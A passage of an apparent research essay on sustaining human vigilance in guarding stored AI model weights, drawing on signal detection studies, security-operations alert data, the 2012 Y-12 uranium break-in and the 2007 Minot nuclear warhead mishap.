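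Training doesn't remove the effect. Wolfe later found it in officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US airline passengers, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes. The most convincing result comes from a hospital, where Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing that they were in a study.

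People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it is rare, even if targets in general are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found 27% of these and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An analyst guarding model weights might therefore handle failed logins competently every day and still miss an unfamiliar sign of theft.

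### Hits, misses and the criterion

Psychologists usually explain the prevalence effect with signal detection theory. Reporting a target that is present is a hit, failing to report it is a miss, and reporting a target that isn't there is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every picture gives the observer some amount of evidence for a target. Pictures with targets give more on average than pictures without them, but the ranges overlap, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones.

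Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It reflects eyesight and skill. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. A stricter criterion reduces both false alarms and hits.

Suppose the evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless pictures and on d′ for dangerous ones. If a proportion p of the pictures contain targets, an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should place the criterion at

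k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p].

When half the pictures contain targets, the logarithm is zero, so the best criterion for an observer with a d′ of 3 is 1.5. The observer then misses about 7% of targets and raises a false alarm on about 7% of harmless pictures. When 1% contain targets, the best criterion rises to about 3.03, and an observer with the same eyesight and skill misses about 51% of targets. In 1,000 pictures with ten targets, raising the criterion from 1.5 to 3.03 still cuts total mistakes from about 67 to about 6, because almost all the false alarms disappear.

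A guard should give more weight to a miss than to a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence goes back to 1.5. The theft of a model's weights would do far more harm than 99 unnecessary phone calls, so an ideal guard would stay suspicious however rare intrusions became. Real people seem to adjust to the frequency they experience, even when told what is at stake.

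Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, provides the best evidence that the criterion moves. Buser and her coauthors tested 71 professional screeners twice, once with threats in half the images and once with threats in one image in eight. Hits and false alarms both fell when threats were rarer, as the theory predicts. The screeners knew the proportions in advance, but their criterion still took about 20 minutes of experience to settle.

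The shift also occurs in the other direction. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. The observers did not speed up when nearly every answer was "yes". Some researchers had suspected that people miss rare targets simply because they get used to answering "no" quickly, but given this result, haste is probably not the whole explanation.

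### One shift or several years

Mackworth measured a decline in detection over two hours, and a rest reversed it. Someone planning a long pause needs to know whether guards do worse in the thirtieth month than in the first, but hardly anyone has measured that.

The most useful field study, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), followed 41 screeners at an international airport for 18 weeks. Software inserted images of fictional weapons and bombs into pictures of real baggage so that the researchers could measure detection without real threats. The hit rate rose slightly among screeners who worked sessions of up to an hour and showed no clear change among those who rotated after 20 minutes. Buser and colleagues attribute such small changes to seasonal differences in baggage. The study found no sign of long-term decline, but 18 weeks is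 short, and immediate feedback on every fictional threat probably helped keep the screeners alert.

Over a longer period, detection at US airports did get worse. Inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to carry test objects such as guns through checkpoints, and screeners missed 13% of them in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The decline may have had little to do with screeners growing tired of watching. GAO blamed monotony in part, but put most weight on rapid turnover, which averaged more than 125% a year at 19 large airports in 1998 and 1999. One airport started its screeners at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant in the building started at $7. With turnover that high, few screeners would have stayed long enough to be worn down by years of boredom.

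If a guard's criterion settles quickly, as Buser's laboratory result suggests it might, detection in a long pause could be poor almost from the start and then stay about the same. The adjustment could take longer than it does with baggage, because intrusions are so rare that a guard who has seen none in a month can't tell whether to expect one a year or one a decade. Some further decline is therefore plausible, but the classic experiments don't show that it happens. A developer that measured vigilance only from the second month onward might record a steady but unsatisfactory level as normal.

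### A thousand false alerts for one intrusion

Human observers usually see only what software has already flagged, but when real intrusions are rare, most of those alerts can still be false. Suppose the systems around a weight store record 100,000 events, one of which is a real intrusion. A detector catches 90% of real intrusions and flags 1% of harmless events. It would produce about 1,000 false alerts and at most one true one, so any given alert would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take more than 80 hours. If the analysts also missed 30% of the real intrusions that reached them, as the radiologists missed cancers, the chance of catching the intrusion would fall from 90% to 63%.

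Catching a larger share of intrusions barely improves these odds. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. Reducing the share of harmless events that it flags from 1% to 0.1% would improve the odds to about 1 in 110. Having fewer harmless events would also help, and idle weights generate fewer of them. At the 1% rate, a store that logs 1,000 events instead of 100,000 would produce about ten false alerts.

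Real alert data are at least as lopsided. A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organization's computers for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of a US supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched an event that had an innocent explanation.

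The center suffered 11 successful attacks in that period, four of which analysts could not have detected from the network alerts. From 2020, a router automatically blocked some suspicious addresses, but people remained the bottleneck. Across the center's 20 years of incident records, 65% of successful attacks needed more than one analyst, and investigations took 53 days on average.

The worked example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a single attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder entered the supercomputing center through a misconfigured database and used the captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which triggered more than 1,000 alerts. A thief who wanted only to copy a model's weights and leave would have less reason to do things that trigger so many alerts.

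Yang and colleagues counted alerts but did not measure how attentive the analysts were. Most of the evidence about alert fatigue, the tendency to take alerts less seriously when there are too many, comes from interviews. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 staff of security operations centers (SOCs), who complained about the volume of alerts but, surprisingly, not about false positives. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 20 more and found a likely reason. Analysts thought most supposed false positives were benign triggers, meaning that the tools had correctly detected something that didn't need a response. That attitude is reasonable, but it could make it easy to dismiss a real intrusion as harmless. In the data breach at the retailer Target, security tools raised alerts before the attack and the SOC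 did not act on them.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) ran one small direct test, reported in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% correctly but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. Perhaps they were relying on familiarity, which works well until an attacker does something new. This reading is tentative because the study had only 12 participants, and none of these studies followed the same analysts for years to see whether they got worse.

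### Exhaustion or boredom

Psychologists disagree about why attention fails during a watch. According to resource theory, concentrating uses up a limited mental supply, so people should do worst when they are busy. In underload theory, the cause is monotony, so they should do worst when little is happening. If underload theory is right, the people guarding stored model weights should be least attentive during a successful pause, because little happens.

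Airport data mostly count against boredom as the reason screeners' performance declines. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study in which screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute saw their hit rate fall from 94% to 87% over half an hour, while the rate for those with less to do held steady. Their own study found the same pattern over sessions of up to an hour. Simple exhaustion doesn't fit the results either, because the busy screeners got faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues favor the explanation that people under pressure save effort by answering more quickly and saying "no" more often. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007), in *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, had similarly found that when certified screeners worked for four hours, detections and false alarms both declined while sensitivity stayed the same.

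Even a slow period at an airport is much busier than a night shift outside a locked server room, so these studies may be a poor guide to real monotony. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), participants in a video surveillance simulation missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials and stated their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single theory will explain everything, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

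It is also unclear how often the decrement appears in real jobs, where Speed and colleagues found mixed evidence. People searching for weeds from aircraft got worse over several hours, but inspectors using electrical probes to look for defects showed no change over four hours. One reason may be that Mackworth's signal vanished at once, so a brief lapse meant a miss, whereas an X-ray image can stay on the screen until the screener decides. A weight store has both kinds of task, since an intruder crosses a live camera feed in seconds but an alert stays in a queue until someone reads it. Guards watching video are therefore more exposed to the vigilance decrement, and analysts working through a queue to the prevalence effect.

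Researchers disagree about how to measure the decline in detection during a watch, and the answer affects the choice of remedy. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed a fall in sensitivity over a watch. Critics replied that many of these falls were artifacts of the sensitivity formula. When observers make almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion can't reduce them any further, so the formula counts the lost hits as a loss of sensitivity. More recent analyses suggest that some of the decline comes from lapses, when the observer isn't attending at all. Rewards or practice might correct a criterion that has become too strict, but they won't help much with an analyst who isn't paying attention.

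### Remedies and their measured effects

Regular rotation is the most common remedy, but the evidence for it at airports is weak. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes on the X-ray machine, and the TSA has used a 30-minute limit whose origin Speed and colleagues could not establish. In Buser's laboratory test, some screeners took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others worked for an hour without a break. Breaks made no difference to detection, although the people without them reported more distress. At the airport, the group with longer sessions found 85.5% of the planted threats and the group with shorter sessions found 85.7%. Differences between individual screeners explained about five and a half times as much of the variation in hits as time, workload and the other measured conditions combined. A developer might gain more from choosing and keeping good watchers than from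 perfecting their rota, though breaks may help keep them.

Feedback has better support. Besides Mackworth's result, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, but that is worth accepting where a false alarm takes an hour of someone's time and a miss could lead to the loss of the model. The failure of pairs suggests that, under the two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard, a second person may not make up for an inattentive colleague, though they can stop a dishonest one.

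Airports try to get a similar benefit continuously by planting fictional threats in roughly 1% to 4% of images. This makes targets less rare and shows managers who is missing them. The FAA was already introducing such a system when GAO reported in 2000. It is unclear how much planting improves the detection of real threats. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen. Screeners may also learn to recognize the fakes. Buser cites a finding that about a third of planted baggage images look unrealistic. Security staff at an AI developer could similarly learn the habits of whoever stages their drills.

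Planted threats are more clearly useful as a measurement, but Buser found that it takes about 100 of them to rate one screener with acceptable reliability. At one staged intrusion a week, an analyst would need almost two years to reach 100. With ten drills a year, a fall in the true detection rate from 90% to 70% would typically mean three misses instead of one, which could easily be chance. A developer would do better to pool results across the team and look for a trend.

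The drills also have to stay equally difficult. In 1999 the FAA ran more tests with easily detected objects and fewer with simulated bombs, then combined the scores. GAO found that the combined scores showed progress when there had been none. A developer under pressure to show that its security had not weakened could make the same mistake without intending to deceive anyone.

Red-team exercises, in which hired attackers try to get in by any method they can, test the whole defense at once. According to Police Magazine, the TSA has run covert tests every day at every US airport and sent screeners who missed something for remedial training. Yet in one set of tests that Claims Journal (2016) describes, screeners around the country missed banned objects 67 times out of 70. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 13% and 20% of earlier decades, because the objects and methods may have been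 much harder to detect. Skilled testers look for weaknesses, so a bad result may reflect a gap in procedures more than a lack of attention. A developer would still benefit from finding such a gap, since a real thief would look for it too.

Automated monitors don't get bored, and they can watch every camera and log at once. But most of them send their alerts to people, whose threshold for treating an alert as real is subject to all the pressures above. OpenAI's 30-minute alert rule has this weakness, and guards at the Y-12 uranium store had grown used to false alarms before the 2012 break-in.

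Software can avoid this by blocking access as soon as it detects something suspicious and leaving a person to decide when to restore it. Wrongly blocking 1% of events would be intolerable in a busy research cluster, but a mistaken block does little harm when nobody is using the weights, so the threshold for blocking can be far lower. The weak point is then the person who restores access. If restoring it takes one click, staff will soon click without looking, and the developer will again be relying on tired people. Requiring a written reason and independent approval from a second person would slow them down. The SOC employees who could rarely justify their correct answers would probably find this irritating, but their explanations would give an auditor something to check.

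## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 uranium store

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Its Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility holds the country's main stock of weapons-grade uranium, more than 100 tons according to one member of Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of the Department of Energy, pays contractors to run the site. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. On July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way to the building and painted slogans on it. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), published a month later, is the fullest public account.

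### Through four fences

The break-in took place at about 4:20 a.m. The activists must first have crossed a fence without sensors on the ridge above the site. Three more chain-link fences surround the building, with a bed of sensors among them. Daniel Poneman, then deputy secretary of energy, testified at a September 2012 hearing that guards should arrive within one or two minutes after someone cuts the first of these three fences (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

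The sensors worked, and guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer posted inside the building, right beside where the activists came through, checked the area with a camera that could swivel and zoom. NNSA allowed only fixed cameras for this job, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and stay out of its view. Two of the activists, already through the first of the three fences and cutting the next, appeared on the officer's screen, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

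The activists cut the last fence, hung banners, splashed human blood on the building and beat on its wall with a hammer. Guards mistook them for maintenance workers and said that such workers often arrived at night without notice. Site managers said that night work needed approval from the guard company and others. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call from a supervisor. By his own account, he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and secured the scene, and the site went into lockdown.

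Officials treated the length of each stage as classified and refused to give it in open session, so the public can compare the expected minute or two only with what the activists had time to do. The activists never got inside the building, and Poneman said many more layers of protection lay between the fences and the uranium. Still, three amateurs with bolt cutters, the kind of attacker that RAND puts at the bottom of its scale, had reached the wall of a building that the government expected to hold off terrorists.

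### Hundreds of false alarms a month

Earlier in 2012 Y-12 had switched on a new security system. C. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force general who reviewed the department's security after the break-in, described it at a second hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). The system cost $60 million to $70 million, and the site had chosen it over a much more expensive option. The site ran it despite flaws that people there knew about. It produced hundreds of false or nuisance alarms a month, which Alston thought had taught guards to treat alarms as equipment faults, and the guards became better at accounting for alarms than at responding to them.

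At 300 false alarms a month, guards would deal with about ten a day. Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general, blamed squirrels and other animals, and said the guards had become somewhat numb to them. The new system had been running for at most seven months, so this happened quickly, which fits the laboratory evidence that people soon adjust to how often a signal is real.

Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. At the September hearing, Representative Cory Gardner described a visit to an Air Force missile base where tumbleweeds and snowdrifts set off alarms several times a day, and the crew checked them. The crew may have been more careful because a congressman was there, but they also had working video and could check an alarm in seconds, whereas at Y-12 somebody often had to go and look.

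### A temporary measure with no end date

The fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. Many other cameras were also out that night, according to a federal official's letter reported by Oak Ridge Today. Y-12 compensated for broken equipment like this by sending an officer to inspect the area when an alarm went off. Every false alarm therefore required a trip, and after several hundred wasted trips it was easy for officers to put off the next one.

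Y-12 was also cutting the guard force that this arrangement depended on. In December 2011 NNSA told the site to plan for less security money. The guard contractor ended nightly interior patrols, ran fewer roving patrols and announced that it would cut 70 jobs. NNSA officials told the Inspector General that the main reasons for the cuts were changes in the site's footprint and better technology. By the summer of 2012, though, guards were making up for shortcomings in some of that technology.

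Federal officials at the site knew that repairs were piling up. They said that under NNSA's new system of contractor governance, they couldn't make the contractor fix a fault once it had been recorded and a compensatory measure was in place. One added that, because of cost and risk calculations, equipment could go unrepaired indefinitely and the compensatory measure would become permanent. Y-12 also lacked a check used at Pantex, NNSA's weapons plant in Texas, where a federal official had to approve each compensatory measure.

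The Department of Energy required staff to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours. Pantex classified its cameras as critical, but Y-12 classified them as "security significant", so their repair could wait. Even for critical items, a senior contractor official gave the repair time as five to ten days and later conceded that such times were only a goal.

After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day. Glenn Podonsky, who ran the department's independent inspection office, told the committee that one camera had taken 24 hours to repair and that another had needed only a circuit breaker reset. Friedman suspected that this was not the full explanation. If Podonsky's inspectors were right, Y-12 had been relying on a compensatory measure instead of making a repair that took a few seconds.

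One security device had a feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but the feature wasn't working. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken, because their routine test checked only that the device was sending a feed.

Some of these departures were habitual rule-breaking. Supervisors dispatched guards by cell phone, although site security plans generally prohibited it, and guard officials believed that swiveling cameras were acceptable for checking alarms. The delayed camera repairs are closer to what Vaughan found at NASA, because Y-12's own classification allowed long delays.

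### Two contractors and one backlog

Babcock & Wilcox Y-12 (B&W) managed the site, including its cameras and sensors. WSI-Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. WSI's guards had to answer the alarms and work around broken cameras, but WSI couldn't order B&W to repair them. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who took part in the later review, told the committee that the two companies communicated poorly and that each could blame the other. Guards often learned that equipment wasn't working only when they tried to use it to check an alarm.

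The $85 million upgrade lengthened the repair backlog because the workers who maintained the old equipment also had to install the new technology, with no extra staff. WSI raised many concerns about the new features and in some cases recommended delaying them. A joint working group agreed that several of these concerns were significant for security. B&W's project manager decided that many of them didn't affect the protection of the uranium and could wait, and after the break-in could not tell the Inspector General exactly how many had been dealt with.

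At Y-12, an expensive attempt to harden security took people away from repairs and produced the false alarms that guards learned to ignore. A developer that uses a long pause to harden its defenses could have similar problems, because the old protection has to keep working until the new protection does, and the developer will probably need the same engineers for both.

### Why the ratings stayed high

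Since at least 2010, official reports had indicated that Y-12's physical security was working as intended, but they all relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves. The federal site office based its quarterly reports on those assessments, and NNSA based its ratings on the quarterly reports. NNSA rated B&W's security work "excellent" for fiscal 2011, which contributed to an incentive fee of $51 million. Representative Loretta Sanchez gave these figures in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) and said that the contractor had drafted the evaluation.

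The same thing had happened at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2008. The laboratory gave itself a passing rating for physical security, and NNSA's managers at the site agreed. When the Energy Department's independent inspectors tested the laboratory, they gave its guards the lowest possible rating.

Accurate information about Y-12 was available too. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the failures, such as whether they left one side of a building uncovered. Thomas D'Agostino, the head of NNSA, said that when reports contain too many indicators, the real one gets lost. Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who led NNSA's review, however, told the committee that people at lower levels had known about the problems and understood their significance, and that middle managers had stopped the information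 from reaching the top.

Independent inspection worked better, but its effect didn't last. In 2008 Podonsky's office tested Y-12 thoroughly, including with mock attacks, and found serious problems. The site made corrections in 2009, including to the cameras, and NNSA confirmed them. Podonsky told the committee he believed these corrections had deteriorated in 2010 and 2011. This is the best evidence of erosion at Y-12 because it compares the same safeguards at different times, and it suggests that successful repairs can fail within two or three years.

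A more recent assessment by the same office, in May 2012, indicated a high probability that Y-12's systems would detect intruders. This gave false reassurance because the inspectors had looked only at the alarm system. During the break-in two months later, the alarms did go off, but everything that was supposed to happen next failed.

Mock attacks can mislead in a similar way. Finan found that managers never prepared for a protest because they assumed that guards who could fight off terrorists could handle anything smaller. An AI developer whose drills all simulate a foreign intelligence service could fail to prepare for an employee walking out with a disk.

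Y-12 may never have deserved its reputation for security. The Energy Department's Inspector General reported in 2004 that two guards had seen computer simulations of a test's scenarios beforehand, and that he had received information about improper conduct in tests at the department's Oak Ridge sites going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 he reported that guards at Oak Ridge spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than the plan required, and that some signed for training they hadn't received. Some of the apparent decay in 2012 may have been an old weakness that nobody had exposed so publicly before.

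### The repairs and how long they lasted

After the break-in, NNSA and its contractors quickly increased patrols, reduced false alarms, brought in the former head of security from Pantex, and suspended nuclear operations until the guards had retrained. They also began adding obstacles around the uranium building, where NNSA had dropped a planned barrier during construction. Officials disagreed about whether NNSA had dropped it because it was unnecessary or to save money. WSI also canceled its plan to cut 70 jobs.

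NNSA first put the guards under B&W's contract, so that one company was responsible for all of the site's security. It later terminated WSI's contract and chose a new company to run Y-12. Six senior contractor managers retired or lost their posts, and the department removed or reassigned six federal officials. WSI's guards fared worse, with five fired, demoted or suspended without pay. Kirk Garland, the first officer on the scene, was among those fired. He had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argued in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the one person who had done his job, since he had apprehended the activists. That is generous given how he apprehended them, but he was not responsible for the camera being left broken. A court later convicted the activists on two federal charges, according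 to Oak Ridge Today.

Poneman told the committee that, by March 2013, Y-12 was repairing broken cameras in an average of 6.5 hours. This is the best sign that the site had restored some discipline, although the figure comes from the department itself. Finan thought the reorganization needed a few more security professionals and only minor budget increases. She expected the change in culture to take years and was not ready to call progress adequate.

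Some poor security practices continued after the break-in. During the inspection that followed, an inspector noticed a copy of a test in a WSI official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. The Inspector General later testified that the test and its answers had gone to the people it was meant to examine. This happened within weeks of the break-in, when everyone at Y-12 knew that outsiders were watching. The pressure to show improvement may have made managers more tempted to cheat.

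The next public check on Y-12's security was the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). As quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, the auditors found that Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrading its physical security system but still had not met NNSA's requirement for a comprehensive way of managing and integrating its security and access controls. The Inspector General had first recommended such a framework to the department in 2004. The finding suggests that the department found it easier to buy equipment than to finish a reform, but it concerns systems and planning, and guards may well have been answering alarms promptly by then.

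Representative Diana DeGette, who had followed these sites for 16 years, described a cycle to the committee. An incident brings an aggressive response, then time passes quietly and everybody relaxes. The laboratories complain about burdensome oversight, officials loosen the rules, and another incident follows. David Trimble of GAO supported her account, saying that Finan had found the same problems in NNSA's security organization that GAO had reported in 2003. If the cycle is typical, a developer that tightened its security in 2026 would be most at risk a few years into a pause, after the people who remember the incidents have moved on.

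### From uranium to weights

A store of withheld weights would resemble Y-12's in several ways. The asset stays where it is, so one shift looks much like another. Nearly all the alarms are false. Guarding also has no visible product, so postponing a repair has no visible effect on most days, while a delayed project or an overspent budget is noticed immediately. NNSA tried to correct this after the break-in by tying the performance measures in its contracts to safety and security. A developer in a complete pause would find that easier in one respect, because security would not compete with production.

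The split between contractors at Y-12 may be the closest parallel, because a developer that uses another company's data center depends on cameras and door sensors that someone else maintains. The developer could avoid part of this problem by writing repair deadlines into its contract with the data center and requiring its own security team to approve any temporary substitute for broken equipment.

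Automatic blocking could cover broken equipment as well as suspicious activity. A developer could block all access to the weights whenever a camera or log that covers them stops working, and restore it only after the repair. Anyone who needs access would then have a reason to get the equipment fixed. Such a rule would have been hard to apply at Y-12, which had uranium to process.

The most important difference is that the theft of a model's weights is harder to detect than the theft of uranium. Inspectors can count uranium, so a theft from Y-12 would eventually show up as a shortage, whereas copying a file leaves nothing missing. The activists also wanted people to know what they had done, and the holes they cut in the fences would have revealed the break-in even if they had left before dawn. Someone who copied a model's weights might leave no trace except in a log, and if that log had been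 out of service for six months, the developer might not learn of the theft until somebody else was running the model.

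## The US Air Force's nuclear units after the Cold War

In August 2007 a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone on board or on the ground knowing. Official reviewers traced the failure to a decline that began in the early 1990s and lasted much longer than the one at Y-12. They blamed the decline largely on lost status, because guarding nuclear weapons had become a job that ambitious people avoided.

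### Six live warheads

Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Technicians replaced the missiles' nuclear warheads with harmless payloads, and a B-52 bomber then carried twelve missiles at a time, six on a pylon under each wing. Before the flight on August 30, Minot's munitions squadron swapped one of the scheduled pylons for another whose parts were closer to expiring. The documents its crews used every day still listed the original pylon, so a crew went to collect that one, whose missiles still had their nuclear warheads. This account comes from the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff.

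Five checks should have caught the mistake. Most involved shining a flashlight through a small window in each missile and reading the label inside. Major General Raaberg reconstructed the sequence for the Air Force in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*. The crew that opened the storage shelter had the pylon out in about 22 minutes, too little time to check everything inside. The tow crew hooked up its trailer without checking the payload. The munitions controller approved the move without opening a database that correctly listed the warheads, and his supervisor had never trained the controllers to use it for this. According to the Defense Science Board, the crew chief at the aircraft should also have verified the load but didn't. The bomber's radar navigator looked at only one missile, which was on the other pylon.

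While the crew was at the shelter, one maintenance supervisor did object, telling the handling section by telephone that the pylon had never been through her shop. The man she spoke to didn't find the pylon on one schedule, but found it on another and on a whiteboard, and let the move go ahead without calling her back. Raaberg had no doubt that she would have stopped the move if the man had called.

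The bomber stood overnight at Minot, then for about nine hours at Barksdale without a special guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017). The crew that came to unload it did the flashlight check properly and found the warheads. At a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), Senator Carl Levin said that nobody had missed them for more than 36 hours. The Air Force stressed that the weapons had never left its custody and the bomber's crew could not have armed them. But the bomber's crew, believing the weapons were harmless, could have dropped them in an emergency.

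### How the checks wore away

The Defense Science Board found that crews at the B-52 bases had been simplifying the procedures for years. The first check should take about 45 minutes and finish before any other work starts, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer during the check. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers whenever bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles. Crews had once marked harmless missiles by putting placards on several sides of a pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 Minot was using sheets of printer paper. Some people no longer thought "verify" meant physically looking at the missile.

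This is a clear case of normalization of deviance, and the habit survived because the shortcuts rarely did any harm. The driver who towed the correct pylon admitted to Raaberg that he had skipped his check because he was sure the missiles were harmless, which they were. Nobody in the crew noticed that the live pylon had no paper signs on it.

Raaberg also reviewed the inspection reports since 1996 and found no sign that Minot was becoming lax. Its bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections and failed one, and had earned high marks in four tests of readiness for war. The one hint was a surprise test in June 2007, when a two-person handling crew failed the same missile check. A sergeant from that crew was doing the same job on the day the warheads left the shelter.

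Officials disagreed about how far the problem went. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Newton repeatedly called the flight an "isolated incident", although he also described an erosion of standards at both bases. Senator John Warner said in a statement to the Senate hearing that these conclusions seemed contradictory. Raaberg found local causes, including absent supervisors and a section chief whose staff felt unable to ask him for help. But bad management at Minot can't be the whole explanation, because the navigator came from Barksdale, where some of the squadron believed spot checks had become a habit.

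### Fifteen years of falling status

Defense Secretary Robert Gates asked a second panel, the Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, to look at the longer history. The panel, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, published its first findings in *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The table combines figures from the two panels.

| Measure | Earlier | By 2007 or 2008 |
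|---|---|---|
| Most senior person in the combatant command focused mainly on nuclear weapons | Four-star general (1990) | Division chief, a colonel's post |
| Nuclear flights in B-52 crew training | 10 of 12 (1992) | None, only a simulator session |
| Inspectors' average nuclear experience | 8.5 years (2003) | 4.9 years |
| Warning before a "no-notice" inspection | Less than an hour (Cold War) | 72 hours |
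| Authorized posts in one munitions unit | 94 | 33 |
| Budget for strategic forces, after inflation | 1990 level | About 65% lower |

The turning point was June 1992, when the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear forces since the 1940s, and divided those forces among three commands with other priorities. Wars in the Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan then kept the bombers busy with conventional weapons. By 2007, B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on nuclear work. One aircraft commander told the Defense Science Board: "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

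Career incentives drew Air Force personnel away from nuclear work and toward overseas deployments. Schlesinger's task force reported that between 2000 and 2007, promotion rates for bomber navigators with nuclear experience were 1 to 14 percent below those of navigators without it. The Air Force had also begun telling promotion boards which candidates had deployed overseas, and its leaders urged people in nuclear posts to volunteer for deployment. When staff were away, their home units still reported their posts as filled, which hid the shortage.

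Both panels accepted that most of the changes were reasonable, and neither claimed that any one of them caused the flight. They argued that together the changes had left too few experienced people to notice a bad habit, and no headquarters above the wing that concentrated on nuclear bombers. Practice also became rare. According to Raaberg, Barksdale's wing prepared bombers for nuclear war about 60 times over three years, when its orders required almost 200.

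Inspections should have exposed the problem, but Schlesinger's task force thought the results made no sense. Units passed only five of ten nuclear safety inspections in 2003, yet they passed all 18 in fiscal 2006 and 2007, when discipline was failing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Welch told senators the scope of inspections had shrunk until they no longer demonstrated readiness.

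Earlier panels had anticipated this. In 1995, one found the bomber units still proud and highly competent but warned that they would lose experience as people moved on. In 1998, another found that expertise in the operational units was still high, but that many people believed a nuclear career had become less promising. The Defense Science Board quotes both and says that few such recommendations had any lasting effect. Status therefore seems to have fallen several years before competence did, because people trained under the old system were still doing the work. A developer might see the same delay, so good results in the second year of a pause would be weak evidence of how well it would perform in the sixth.

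The funding figures are less convincing, because the United States was also cutting its deployed strategic warheads by about 75%, and the budget may have fallen no faster than the number of weapons. Schlesinger's task force replied that the work had not become proportionally simpler, since the Air Force had retired only seven of its 20 types of nuclear system. That seems fair, because a smaller arsenal still needs trained crews, inspectors and guards around the clock.

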